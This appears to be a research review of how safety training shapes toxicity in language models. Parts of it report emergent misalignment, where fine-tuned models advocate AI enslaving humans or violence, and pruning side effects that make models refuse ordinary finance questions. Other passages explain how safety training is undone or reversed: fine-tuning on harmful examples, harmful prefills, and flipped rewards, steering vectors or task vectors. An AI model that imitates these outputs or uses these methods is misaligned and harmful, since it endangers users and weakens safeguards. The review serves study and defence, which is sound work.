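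The correction changes the explanation of how DPO works, but it doesn't suggest that DPO deletes anything. In all four models, the neurons' values before and after training had a cosine similarity of 0.99. Yang and colleagues describe the harmful capabilities as "merely thinly masked" and suggest that a small disturbance anywhere in the model might expose them, although they didn't test this. Their analysis also assumes that toxicity is a single direction. When they tried three directions in GPT-2, many neurons pointed towards toxicity along one and away from it along another, so the four groups no longer made sense.

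### Does toxicity come back?

If DPO leaves the ability to write toxic text in place, a little retraining should bring some of the toxicity back. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, tested this with Perspective toxicity scores on RealToxicityPrompts. DPO lowered GPT-2 medium's score from 0.513 to 0.224. Fine-tuning on ten toxic examples then raised it to 0.357, undoing 46 percent of the reduction. The same retraining undid 25 percent of the reduction in Gemma 2B, another base model. Fine-tuning on a thousand non-toxic examples had little effect on GPT-2 but raised Gemma's score as much as the toxic examples did.

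The researchers compared DPO with their own method, REPO, which targets the activations directly. REPO trains a small classifier to detect toxic text from the activations at each token, and trains the model to produce activations that the classifier can't tell apart. It also keeps the model's predictions on harmless text close to the original. REPO changed GPT-2 mainly in its later layers and at the toxic words themselves, whereas DPO's changes were smaller and more spread out. Retraining on the ten toxic examples undid 29 percent of REPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 and 15 percent in Gemma, so erasing the internal signal made the reduction more durable than DPO's, though still partly reversible.

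Another method in the comparison, circuit breakers, disrupts the activations that lead to harmful text. It lowered GPT-2's toxicity score from 0.513 to 0.332, but after training on the same ten examples, the score rose to 0.678. This looks like inversion, but it isn't clear how much circuit breakers contributed to the increase. Training on toxic text can make an untreated model more toxic too, and the researchers didn't report what the ten examples would do to the original GPT-2.

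DPO is also only one of the methods developers use. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with six preference methods, then measured how easily a linear probe could tell preferred replies from rejected ones. Two of the methods made this easier. PPO, the standard algorithm for RLHF, made little difference, and DPO made it harder in two of the three models. The training data covered general preferences, not toxicity, but the results give good reason not to assume that every method changes a model the way DPO does.

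### Safety training and the first words of a reply

Training can also affect some parts of a reply more than others. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models. It used 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer, and measured the KL divergence between each chat model's predictions and its base model's at every token of the answer. The predictions differed sharply over the first few tokens but were close once the harmful answer was under way.

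Refusals usually start with a stock phrase. The Llama chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 percent of its replies to harmful requests. The Llama base model, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests, but starting its reply with a refusal phrase reduced this to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent, depending on the phrase. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by making a few openings more likely.

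The probability of a harmful reply is a product:

P(harmful reply) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

Suppose a model produces a harmful opening once in a thousand attempts and then continues it 90 percent of the time. It would give a harmful reply in only 0.09 percent of attempts and do very well on an ordinary safety test, even though training might not have changed how often it continues a harmful opening.

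Qi and colleagues argue that standard training does little to change how likely a model is to continue a harmful answer once it has started one. People who write example replies don't start to answer a harmful request and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a chatbot that has learned to open with a refusal rarely gets far enough into a harmful answer to lose reward for continuing.

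They tested the idea by giving the Llama chat model the opening of a harmful answer. The model continued harmfully 42 percent of the time when the opening was five tokens long and 57 percent when it was 40. They then fine-tuned the model on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal, mixed with ordinary instructions to preserve its other abilities. The rates fell to 2.8 and 4.5 percent. Answer quality fell only slightly, with a judge preferring the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 51.8 percent of the time before the retraining and 49.5 percent after it. The deeper training gave only limited protection against further fine-tuning on harmful examples.

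A separate experiment addressed that weakness by penalising changes to the first five tokens of the model's replies during fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples raised the Llama chat model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 88.9 percent. With the penalty, the rate rose only to 4.6 percent. This is further evidence that much of the model's safety depended on how its replies began.

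Later work suggests that this shallowness isn't inevitable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged version of DPO suppressed unsafe replies about three times as strongly in total as standard DPO. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. Models also seem to represent harm internally long after the opening. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes taking the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, inserting it partway through a reply, and reading the activations there. The signal that the text was harmful became clearer as the reply went on and was much stronger at the marker than at the reply's own words.

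Qi and colleagues measured compliance with harmful requests, so their result may not fully apply to toxic language. A model can avoid writing a hateful post by opening with a refusal, but no standard opening distinguishes a polite answer from a rude one, and an insult can appear in any sentence. Training against insults may therefore have to affect more of the reply than just the opening.

### Pruning the weights behind harmful replies

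These studies show that harmful abilities survive training, but they don't identify which weights those abilities depend on in a modern chatbot. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) investigated this by pruning, or setting selected weights to zero. They worked mainly with the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B.

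First they collected harmful replies from a copy of each model whose refusals they had disabled. Then they estimated how much each weight helped to produce those replies. If *L* is the loss on a harmful reply (minus the logarithm of its probability) and *w* is a weight, setting the weight to zero changes the loss by approximately:

−*w* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

A large positive value means the reply would become much less likely without that weight. The researchers made a similar estimate for ordinary instructions and removed from the list any weight that mattered for those. They then set the weights still on the list to zero and tested the model on new requests.

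The researchers pruned only about 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of each model's parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. The pruned models tended to refuse even when their reply already had a harmful opening. When the researchers also disabled refusals, the models often produced repetitive or incoherent text instead of a usable answer.

Pruning did not stop harmful replies completely. In the hardest test, which combined disabled refusals with a harmful opening, Llama's StrongREJECT score was 0.67 without pruning and 0.35 with it. The pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46.

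The choice of weights mattered. Pruning the same number of random weights of similar size had almost no effect, and pruning the next weights on the list had a smaller effect than pruning the first ones. The researchers also used trivia questions to try to prune factual knowledge in the same way, but they couldn't separate it from the model's other abilities. The method therefore doesn't always isolate what it targets.

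Weights that the researchers identified using only malware requests also mattered for hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. Because malware and hate speech have little vocabulary in common, the shared weights probably have more to do with answering requests that the model has learned to refuse than with abusive language itself.

Orgad and colleagues caution that pruning can identify weights that harmful replies depend on, but not the whole mechanism. If pruning certain weights makes harmful replies much rarer, those weights are necessary for the model's usual way of producing them. They aren't sufficient, because a model with every other weight set to zero doesn't work at all. Writing a hateful post also takes grammar, vocabulary and factual knowledge, which the model uses for everything else.

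### How safety training rearranges those weights

The weights behind harmful replies are harder to separate from the other weights in a base model than in a chat model. Orgad and colleagues measured how far they could reduce harmful replies before accuracy on trivia questions fell by more than 5 percentage points. To test for harmful replies, they gave the model the opening of a harmful answer. They reduced harmful replies by 92 percent in the Llama chat model but only 48 percent in its base model. The Qwen base models were an exception, with reductions of more than 93 percent. But those models already refused some requests, so their pre-training data may have included examples of refusals.

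The researchers could make a more detailed comparison with OLMo 3 7B because they had copies of the model from successive stages of training. They tested the last three stages a second time with refusals disabled. The table shows the largest reduction in harmful replies achieved with a loss of at most 10 points of trivia accuracy.

| Stage of OLMo 3 7B | Reduction with refusals working | Reduction with refusals disabled |
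|---|---|---|
| First stage of pre-training | 47% | not tested |
| Second stage of pre-training | 55% | not tested |
| Training on longer texts | 78% | not tested |
| Fine-tuning on example replies | 82% | 39% |
| DPO | 98% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |

After fine-tuning on example replies, pruning worked mostly by making the model refuse more often. When the researchers disabled refusals, more than half of the effect disappeared. After DPO, pruning worked almost as well with refusals disabled, which suggests that training had by then concentrated the ability to produce harmful replies in a smaller and more separate set of weights.

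This is compatible with the finding that DPO hardly changes a model, because the studies used different training and measured different things. Lee and Yang and their colleagues briefly trained base models against toxic continuations, while OLMo went through a developer's full training sequence. A model's weights can change in ways that make harmful replies easier to cut out, even if the model can still write them.

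The OLMo comparison can't show that DPO itself caused the change, because each stage also adds other kinds of training. Orgad and colleagues say that showing this would require a controlled experiment. Training a model to follow instructions doesn't seem to be enough. A Mistral chat model without explicit safety training showed only a 12 percent reduction with refusals disabled, when the researchers allowed a loss of 5 points. Model size also matters, as they couldn't separate harmful replies from other abilities in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters but clearly could at 14 and 32 billion.

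### What survives pruning, and what it costs

Pruned models could still recognise harm. The pruned Llama model scored 4.2 out of 5 when asked to explain why a request was harmful, compared with 4.6 before pruning, although the researchers had to write the start of its answer because it otherwise refused to explain. But it also labelled 32 percent of benign requests as harmful, up from 2 percent before pruning.

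Refusing and producing harmful text also seem to depend on different parts of the model. Orgad and colleagues could account for refusals with a band of neighbouring layers making up 11 to 16 percent of the total, but harmful replies depended on weights spread across at least half of the layers.

Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples restored much, but not all, of the pruned models' ability to write harmful replies, so pruning had not erased the underlying knowledge. Some replies had the format of a harmful answer but little useful content, and a judge model rated them less useful to a malicious person than the unpruned models' replies.

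One example shows why the choice of measure matters. When asked for a poem praising genocide, the unpruned version of the retrained Llama model wrote one, while the pruned version wrote a poem condemning genocide. The first poem's StrongREJECT score was 0.36, and the second's was 0.47.

The researchers also fine-tuned the models on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, and then gave them harmful requests with no further attack. These are the StrongREJECT scores:

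| Model | Not pruned | Pruned before fine-tuning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.300 | 0.036 | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.204 | 0.083 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.224 | 0.153 | 32% |

Pruning helped in every case, but it helped the largest model least, so it may help much bigger chatbots even less. However, harmful replies became easier to separate from harmless ones as the Qwen models grew.

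The main side effect was over-refusal. The Llama model's refusal rate on harmless personal finance questions rose from 2.3 to 70.1 percent. The Qwen models still answered most of these questions, but the 14B version now apologised first in 73 percent of cases and the 32B version in 46 percent. All three models also became worse at following instructions. Orgad and colleagues present the method as a way to study models, not as a finished defence.

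They also applied it to emergent misalignment, the broadly malicious behaviour that can follow training on a narrow kind of bad example. For each of three sets of examples (bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports), they identified the weights involved, pruned them from the original model and then trained it on the bad examples. The pruned models learned to give the bad advice just as well but were less likely to behave maliciously on unrelated subjects. Pruning the weights identified from one set often reduced the misalignment caused by another, although one of the Qwen models became noticeably worse at coding. Pruning the weights behind harmful replies reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by less. Answering harmful requests and becoming broadly malicious therefore seem to depend on largely different weights.

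## Can a control that lowers toxicity be reversed to raise it?

Many methods that make a model less toxic work by adding a reward, a change to the weights or a shift in the activations. In principle, developers could subtract it instead, which could make the model more toxic than it was originally rather than just remove the control. The clearest demonstrations are dated because they used GPT-2, a 2019 base model with no safety training. The few studies of newer, safety-trained models find it much harder to raise toxicity than to lower it.

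### Reversing the reward

In the earlier example with two possible replies, RLHF lowered the chance of the toxic reply from 20 percent to about 0.5 percent. If the two rewards change places and *β* stays at 0.5, the same formula gives the opposite result:

| | Toxic reply | Polite reply |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before training | 20% | 80% |
| Reversed reward | +1 | −1 |
| exp(reward/*β*) | exp(2) ≈ 7.389 | exp(−2) ≈ 0.135 |
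| Old probability × exp(reward/*β*) | 1.478 | 0.108 |
| Probability after training | 93.2% | 6.8% |

Removal would only bring the toxic reply back to 20 percent, so a rise to 93 percent is inversion.

This calculation assumes that the reversed training starts from the original model. Suppose it starts from the detoxified chatbot instead, and the drift penalty measures drift from there. The two rounds of training then cancel out:

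*π*₀ · exp(*r*/*β*) · exp(−*r*/*β*) = *π*₀

The probability of the toxic reply returns to exactly 20 percent, so the same reversed reward now only removes the effect of the safety training. A second reversed round, or a single round with half the drift penalty, would raise the probability to 93 percent. In this simple model, safety training gives some protection against inversion, because the reversed training has to undo it before it can raise the probability above its original level.

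Reversing the reward trains the model to write whatever the labellers rated lowest. That may be insults, but it may also be nonsense, which isn't toxic.

### The 2019 sign error

OpenAI once accidentally reversed the reward it was using to train a language model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes training a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue book extracts in a positive and happy way. Labellers picked the best of four continuations. OpenAI instructed them to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive. When the training worked as intended, a model trained on 5,000 of these choices produced text that labellers preferred to ordinary GPT-2's 88 percent of the time.

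In one run, a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training finished.

The text stayed fluent because of a second reversal. Ziegler and colleagues point out that reversing the reward would usually produce incoherent text. They don't write out the algebra, but the likely reason is that their full reward includes the drift penalty:

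*R* = *r* − *β* log(*π*/*π*₀)

Reversing all of *R* gives −*r* + *β* log(*π*/*π*₀), which rewards the model for drifting away from ordinary English. However, the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the penalty's two sign changes cancelled out, leaving −*r* − *β* log(*π*/*π*₀). The model therefore learned to write what labellers would like least, while the penalty kept it close to natural language.

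The penalty prevents the model from writing meaningless text that scores well. In another experiment, they left it out when they trained GPT-2 to get high scores from a classifier that recognised positive product reviews. The model wrote strings of words such as "easily easily easily".

OpenAI's blog post *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) calls the result of the bug "maximally bad output". It suggests copying Toyota's Andon cord, which stops a production line, so that any labeller could halt a training run that was going wrong.

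The GPT-2 accident is good evidence that reversing a reward can do more than remove a control, because ordinary GPT-2 doesn't turn every innocent opening into sexual content. The labels that taught the reward model what to avoid also determined what the reversed training produced, which illustrates a worry now known as the alignment paradox. But the model had no safety training to overcome, and explicit text isn't necessarily abusive. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that changing the rewards in a method normally used to make models safer can remove their safety training. However, its tests measured whether the models complied with harmful requests, not whether they became more toxic than their base models.

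### Labels for toxic and non-toxic text

A developer can also train a model on both toxic and non-toxic text and use a label in the input to choose which kind it produces. Gehman and colleagues tried this with GPT-2. They trained the model further on documents that each began with a "toxic" or "non-toxic" label, then placed the non-toxic label before each prompt. This lowered the toxicity probability only slightly, from 0.48 to 0.44 on harmless prompts and from 0.88 to 0.84 on toxic ones.

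Reversing this control would take no further training, because the model was already trained on toxic documents preceded by the toxic marker. Whoever writes the input would only have to change the marker. Gehman and colleagues gave results only for the non-toxic marker, which had little effect, so the toxic one may not have had much either.

*HelpSteer* (2023) describes a later version of the idea that uses numbers instead of two labels. The researchers trained Llama 2 70B, a much larger model, on replies rated for several attributes, including toxicity. When they used the model, they set toxicity to 0. Setting a higher number would be the natural way to reverse the control, but the model would have to imitate toxic replies from its training data, which may not contain many because it is a collection of assistant replies.

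### Reweighting the next word

Some controls leave the model unchanged and alter how the software chooses the next token. The simplest gives each token a fixed bonus or penalty based on its association with toxic text. When Gehman and colleagues did this with GPT-2, the toxicity probability on harmless prompts fell from 0.48 to 0.39. But the adjustment is the same in every context, and many words are abusive only in certain sentences.

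Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used two extra language models to take context into account. They fine-tuned one on non-toxic comments and the other on toxic comments. Let *P*(*w*) be the original model's probability for the next token *w*, *P*⁺(*w*) the non-toxic model's and *P*⁻(*w*) the toxic model's. The new probability is proportional to:

*P*(*w*) · (*P*⁺(*w*)/*P*⁻(*w*))^*α*

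The ratio is above 1 for tokens that are more likely under the non-toxic model than under the toxic model, and below 1 for tokens that are less likely. The strength of the control is set by *α*. If *α* is zero, the original probabilities stay the same, and if it is negative, the ratio is inverted. This is the RLHF formula in another form, with log(*P*⁺/*P*⁻) as the reward and 1/*α* in place of *β*.

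Suppose only three words could follow "Your idea is":

| | wrong | clever | stupid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Non-toxic model | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Toxic model | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Ratio of non-toxic to toxic | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Result with *α* = 1 | 41.4% | 55.2% | 3.4% |
| Result with *α* = −1 | 41.4% | 3.4% | 55.2% |

Switching the control off would return "stupid" to 20 percent. Reversing it makes "stupid" the most likely word.

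On 10,000 harmless prompts, DExperts lowered the toxicity probability of GPT-2 Large from 0.520 to 0.128. It also lowered that of a small version of GPT-3 from 0.515 to 0.111. Liu and colleagues could use this model only through OpenAI's servers, but they needed just the probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens.

Their main toxicity results all use a positive *α*, but they tested both signs on sentiment, with models trained on positive and negative film reviews. On neutral prompts, GPT-2 wrote positive text 50 percent of the time. A positive *α* raised this to 94 percent, and a negative *α* of the same size lowered it to 4 percent. The text became less natural by about the same amount in both directions, with perplexity rising from 29 to 46.

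Steering against the tone of the prompt worked better in the negative direction. Negative steering made 64 percent of continuations negative on prompts that nearly always led to positive text, while positive steering made only 36 percent positive on prompts that always led to negative text. Liu and colleagues suspect that it is easier to turn a positive text negative than the reverse. If toxicity works the same way, a base model could be easier to make toxic than to detoxify.

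DExperts samples only from tokens that are already fairly likely under the original model. It discards the rest before applying the ratio, so reversing the sign can't bring them back. This should make reversal less effective on a safety-trained chatbot, because insults are seldom among its more likely next words.

In *Leashing the Inner Demons*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) ran a similar control in both directions on toxicity itself, and their results fit this explanation. They trained a copy of GPT-2 Large on toxic text that GPT-2 had written, then used the copy to re-rank the original model's candidates for each token. They favoured candidates to which the copy assigned a low probability when they wanted to detoxify the text, and a high probability when they wanted to make it more toxic. The table shows average Perspective scores, multiplied by 100.

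| Prompts | Candidates per token | Original | Detoxified | Made more toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story ideas | 10 | 21.6 | 14.0 | 24.0 |
| Story ideas | 40 | 20.9 | 14.0 | 27.7 |
| Highly toxic prompts | 10 | 49.2 | 26.1 | 58.0 |
| Highly toxic prompts | 40 | 47.0 | 24.2 | 59.6 |

Every score in the last column is higher than the original model's, so reversing the control made the model more toxic than it was without the control. On story ideas, toxicity rose by 2.4 points with ten candidate words and by 6.8 with 40, probably because abusive words rarely reach the top ten after a harmless opening. On highly toxic prompts, detoxification lowered the score by about 23 points, while reversal raised it by only 9 to 13. The more toxic text was also more repetitive.

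These results all come from models without safety training. *DLM-SWAI* (An and Han, 2026) tested fixed word scores on two newer models trained to follow instructions. Both are diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and, over several rounds, fill in the words they give the highest probability, instead of writing from left to right.

Steering succeeded 92.5 percent of the time towards non-toxic text but only 15.4 percent of the time towards toxic text. Asking for toxic text in the prompt worked better, at 30 percent. An and Han attribute the imbalance to safety examples in the models' training. That is plausible, but they give no comparable scores for unsteered text. A model that rarely writes toxic text would do well on the non-toxic test without steering, so the gap may exaggerate how much better steering works towards non-toxic text.

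### Adding and subtracting weights

It is also possible to do arithmetic with a model's weights. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the original weights, *θ*, from the new ones. They call the difference a task vector, *τ*:

*τ* = *θ*(toxic) − *θ*

They then made new models by adding a multiple of the vector to the original weights:

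*θ*(new) = *θ* + *λτ*

Setting *λ* to 1 gives the toxic model, and setting it to 0 gives the original. A negative *λ* moves the weights away from the toxic model. The researchers used Detoxify to score 1,000 texts from each version and measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles.

| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
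| Task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Random vector of the same size added | 4.8% | 16.4 |

Subtracting the vector reduced toxicity more than fine-tuning on non-toxic comments did, and it damaged the model's predictions less. The random vector made no difference, so the effect depended on the direction of the change, not just its size.

To build their control, Ilharco and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-2 on toxic comments, producing a model that wrote toxic text about 12 times as often as the original. Anyone with the control's vector and the original weights could recreate that model by adding the vector instead of subtracting it. This reverses the control, but it achieves nothing that the fine-tuning hadn't already done. The toxic model also predicted Wikipedia text almost as well as the original, so making a model toxic doesn't have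 to make it less fluent.

*Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that subtracting an ordinary task vector made from toxic examples from Llama 2 7B couldn't reduce toxicity effectively without harming the model's reasoning and general knowledge. The vector included changes that other kinds of fine-tuning also make, which the researchers identified by comparing it with task vectors from seven models trained on unrelated material, including physics books and instructions. Subtracting only the part specific to toxicity worked much better. Because the ordinary vector changes more than toxicity, adding it to a model could have side effects too.

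### Steering the activations

Lee and colleagues made GPT-2 less toxic by steering its activations away from a toxicity direction. If *x* is the list of activations and *v* is the direction, the general formula is:

*x*(new) = *x* + *αv*

Researchers often find *v* by averaging the activations over toxic examples and over non-toxic ones, then subtracting the second average from the first. The effect on the model's toxicity reading is easy to work out:

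*x*(new) · *v* = *x · v* + *α*(*v · v*)

Since *v · v* is positive, a positive *α* raises the reading and a negative *α* of the same size lowers it by the same amount. But the rest of the model, which turns the changed activations into text, may not respond equally in both directions.

The same formula works for other traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, covers persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as "evil". Software can find a persona vector from a plain description of the trait, and a negative *α* suppresses that trait.

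Steering can greatly reduce toxicity. *DeStein* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lowered toxicity probability from 0.567 to 0.061 in GPT-2 Large and from 0.550 to 0.170 in Llama 2 7B. However, the Llama model's perplexity rose from 17.7 to 29.2. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) reports that toxicity fell roughly eightfold in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, with little loss of quality.

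Steering recent models towards toxicity has been less successful. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters, as the models summarised chats, news stories and scientific papers. Sentiment, topic and reading level shifted gradually as the steering grew stronger. Toxicity barely changed until the steering was strong enough to ruin the text. The models then tended to repeat abusive words in a loop instead of writing fluent insults.

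Braun and colleagues think safety training is the likely reason. The task may also have contributed, because there is little reason to insult anyone in a summary of a scientific paper. The toxicity and sentiment directions were also not fully separate. In Qwen 32B, steering towards toxicity made summaries more negative, but steering towards negative sentiment didn't make them noticeably more toxic.

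The loss of fluency isn't a dependable safeguard. When the researchers combined steering with written instructions, toxicity rose in one of the Llama models without the text breaking down completely. Larger models also stayed coherent under steering that badly damaged smaller ones.

Some researchers raise toxicity deliberately for a useful purpose. In *ConVAWG*, Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) created more than 6,000 artificial conversations to help train systems that detect abuse of women and girls. Real conversations of this kind are hard to obtain for privacy and legal reasons. The researchers had GPT-5.2 write the conversations, then used activation steering to rewrite some of the abuser's messages. They made the steering stronger as the abuse escalated and left the other messages unchanged.

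Human raters gave the full collection 4.57 out of 5 for realistic toxicity. On a smaller set of ten scenarios, the complete system scored 4.40, compared with 4.10 for GPT-5.2 on its own. The complete system also planned each story and drew on real case reviews, so the difference can't be attributed to steering alone. But the high ratings suggest that researchers can steer individual messages towards abuse without making the whole conversation incoherent.

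### What limits reversal

Reversing a control requires access to it. A reward acts only during training, so reversing it means training the model again. Task vectors require access to the model's weights, steering to its activations, and DExperts to its probabilities for the next token. Users of a hosted chatbot normally have none of these. Downloading an open-weight model provides all three, but not necessarily the other components of a control. For instance, a developer can release a chatbot without the reward model used to train it, and someone who wanted to reverse that reward would have to build a substitute.

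Switching off a filter that blocks text removes the control but doesn't reverse it, because users then see whatever the model produces. Reversing the filter, so that it blocks polite replies and lets toxic ones through, wouldn't make the model write toxic replies more often. A chatbot that writes a toxic reply 0.5 percent of the time would still do so at that rate, and users would get no reply the rest of the time. The filter could show users toxic replies more often only by choosing among several drafts, and the model would still have to write the toxic ones.

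A list of banned words also can't be reversed to raise toxicity. Gehman and colleagues tested one that set the probability of every listed word to zero, which lowered GPT-2's toxicity probability on harmless prompts from 0.48 to 0.43. Deleting the list would bring it back to 0.48. The ban has no negative version because a probability can't be less than zero, so making the listed words more likely would require a different control.

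A very strong setting can damage the text whether the control is lowering toxicity or raising it. When An and Han applied a very strong bias towards politeness, a question about a video game turned into "for you" repeated over and over. Their measure of success kept rising as the bias grew, even after the text was useless. A high toxicity score after reversal could mislead in the same way, since a string of repeated swear words may score as highly as a fluent threat.

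Researchers disagree about how much the risk of reversal matters. Liu and colleagues warn that any controllable method of detoxification could also generate hateful text, including extremist material. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, are less concerned about their own method. It leaves the wording of a prompt unchanged but adjusts its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its words inside the model, in small steps that make the reply less toxic. On a set of difficult prompts, GPT-2 Large wrote toxic text in at least one of three attempts 64 percent of the time, and the method reduced this to 0.3 percent.

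Saglam and Kalogerias acknowledge that taking the steps in the opposite direction would raise toxicity. They don't believe this would have "meaningful malicious utility", because the method is for base models that only continue text. This argument is reasonable for GPT-2, which already wrote toxic text for most of those prompts, but it is less reassuring for open-weight chatbots with safety training, since anyone who runs one can change its embeddings too. Their assessment is a judgement about likely misuse and isn't based on an experiment on such a chatbot.

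## Can narrow training turn a polite model toxic across the board?

Reversing a toxicity control is deliberate, but fine-tuning can also make a model more toxic by accident, even when the training examples contain no insults or threats. In emergent misalignment, training a model on something narrow, such as faulty code, leads it to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. This happens only in some models, and even those often answer normally.

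### The insecure code experiment

The effect became known in February 2025. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment and follow-up work. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with a reply that contained only code with a security flaw and no warning to the user.

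As expected, the new model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. But it also answered ordinary questions by claiming that AI should enslave humans, praising Nazi ideology or giving violent advice. On eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. Another language model judged the answers and discarded incoherent ones. The researchers had picked those eight questions because they produced interesting behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was only 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

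Betley and colleagues trained three other kinds of model for comparison: one on secure code, one on the same insecure code but with requests that asked for it, for instance to teach a class, and one to comply with harmful requests. None became broadly malicious in the same way. The classroom version is the most informative because only the requests differed from the original training data. The researchers concluded that the apparent intent behind the examples matters, not just their content.

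Training on insecure code had a different effect from removing a guardrail. The model trained to comply answered harmful requests but wasn't malicious unprompted, whereas the insecure-code model typically still refused harmful requests but gave malicious answers to harmless ones.

In the published *Peer Review File*, one of the journal's referees doubts that this is new. The referee argues that earlier work had already found a single direction that controls refusal, so it is unsurprising that narrow training can undo refusals everywhere. Betley and colleagues reply that refusals prevent misuse by the user, while their models cause harm without a malicious user. The comparison with the compliant model supports their reply, as do Orgad and colleagues' pruning experiments, in which the two behaviours depended on largely different weights.

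Even training on number sequences can make a model give misaligned answers. Betley and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue thousands of number sequences. It often chose numbers with bad associations, such as 666. They then trained a fresh copy on the sequences without the instruction. This copy gave some misaligned answers, mostly when the question had the same format as the training examples.

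### How often it happens

The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the model and the training examples. GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, gave misaligned answers about half the time after training on insecure code. Other researchers have since trained models on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law and security. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues trained four open-weight models on this advice in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). The table gives their results for two of the models, along with earlier results for GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 32B. The studies used different training settings, so small differences between rows mean little.

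| Model | Insecure code | Medical advice | Legal advice | Security advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 48% | 40% | 51% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0% | 18% | 5% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 27B | not tested | 35% | 25% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | not tested | 23% | 24% | 27% |

Insecure code alone seldom has this effect on open-weight models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 such models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only the two largest chat models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became more misaligned in both training runs. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that models need more than about 200 billion parameters to be consistently affected. That may be true of code, but the table shows that training on bad advice affects much smaller models.

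The test gave models the start of a sentence to finish, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship. The copy trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun and making them beg for their life.

The two groups disagree about whether stopping the training early would help. Betley and colleagues tracked Qwen2.5-Coder 32B during training and found no clean gap between learning to write insecure code and becoming misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein found such a gap in five of the seven runs that produced misalignment. In those five, the model had learned at least 90 percent of the coding task before its misalignment differed significantly from that of the copy trained on secure code. Schreiber and Goldstein's evidence covers more models, but a difference too small to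 be statistically significant could still matter in a widely used chatbot.

### Bad advice and rewards for wrong answers

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports OpenAI's own investigation. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set.

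Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, and none of the sets of correct answers did. The subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than the obvious ones, many of which were cartoonishly bad.

To measure this, Wang and colleagues used 44 questions about subjects such as health, dangerous activities, power and opinions of humanity. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. For example, when asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the original GPT-4o suggested freelance work and selling valuables. The copy trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

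Thousands of written examples might teach a model a lot about the character of whoever wrote them. Reinforcement learning gives it much less information, because the only feedback on a reply is a number. Wang and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded insecure code or wrong answers about health, law or car maintenance. The model also became misaligned. They take this as a sign that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it internally.

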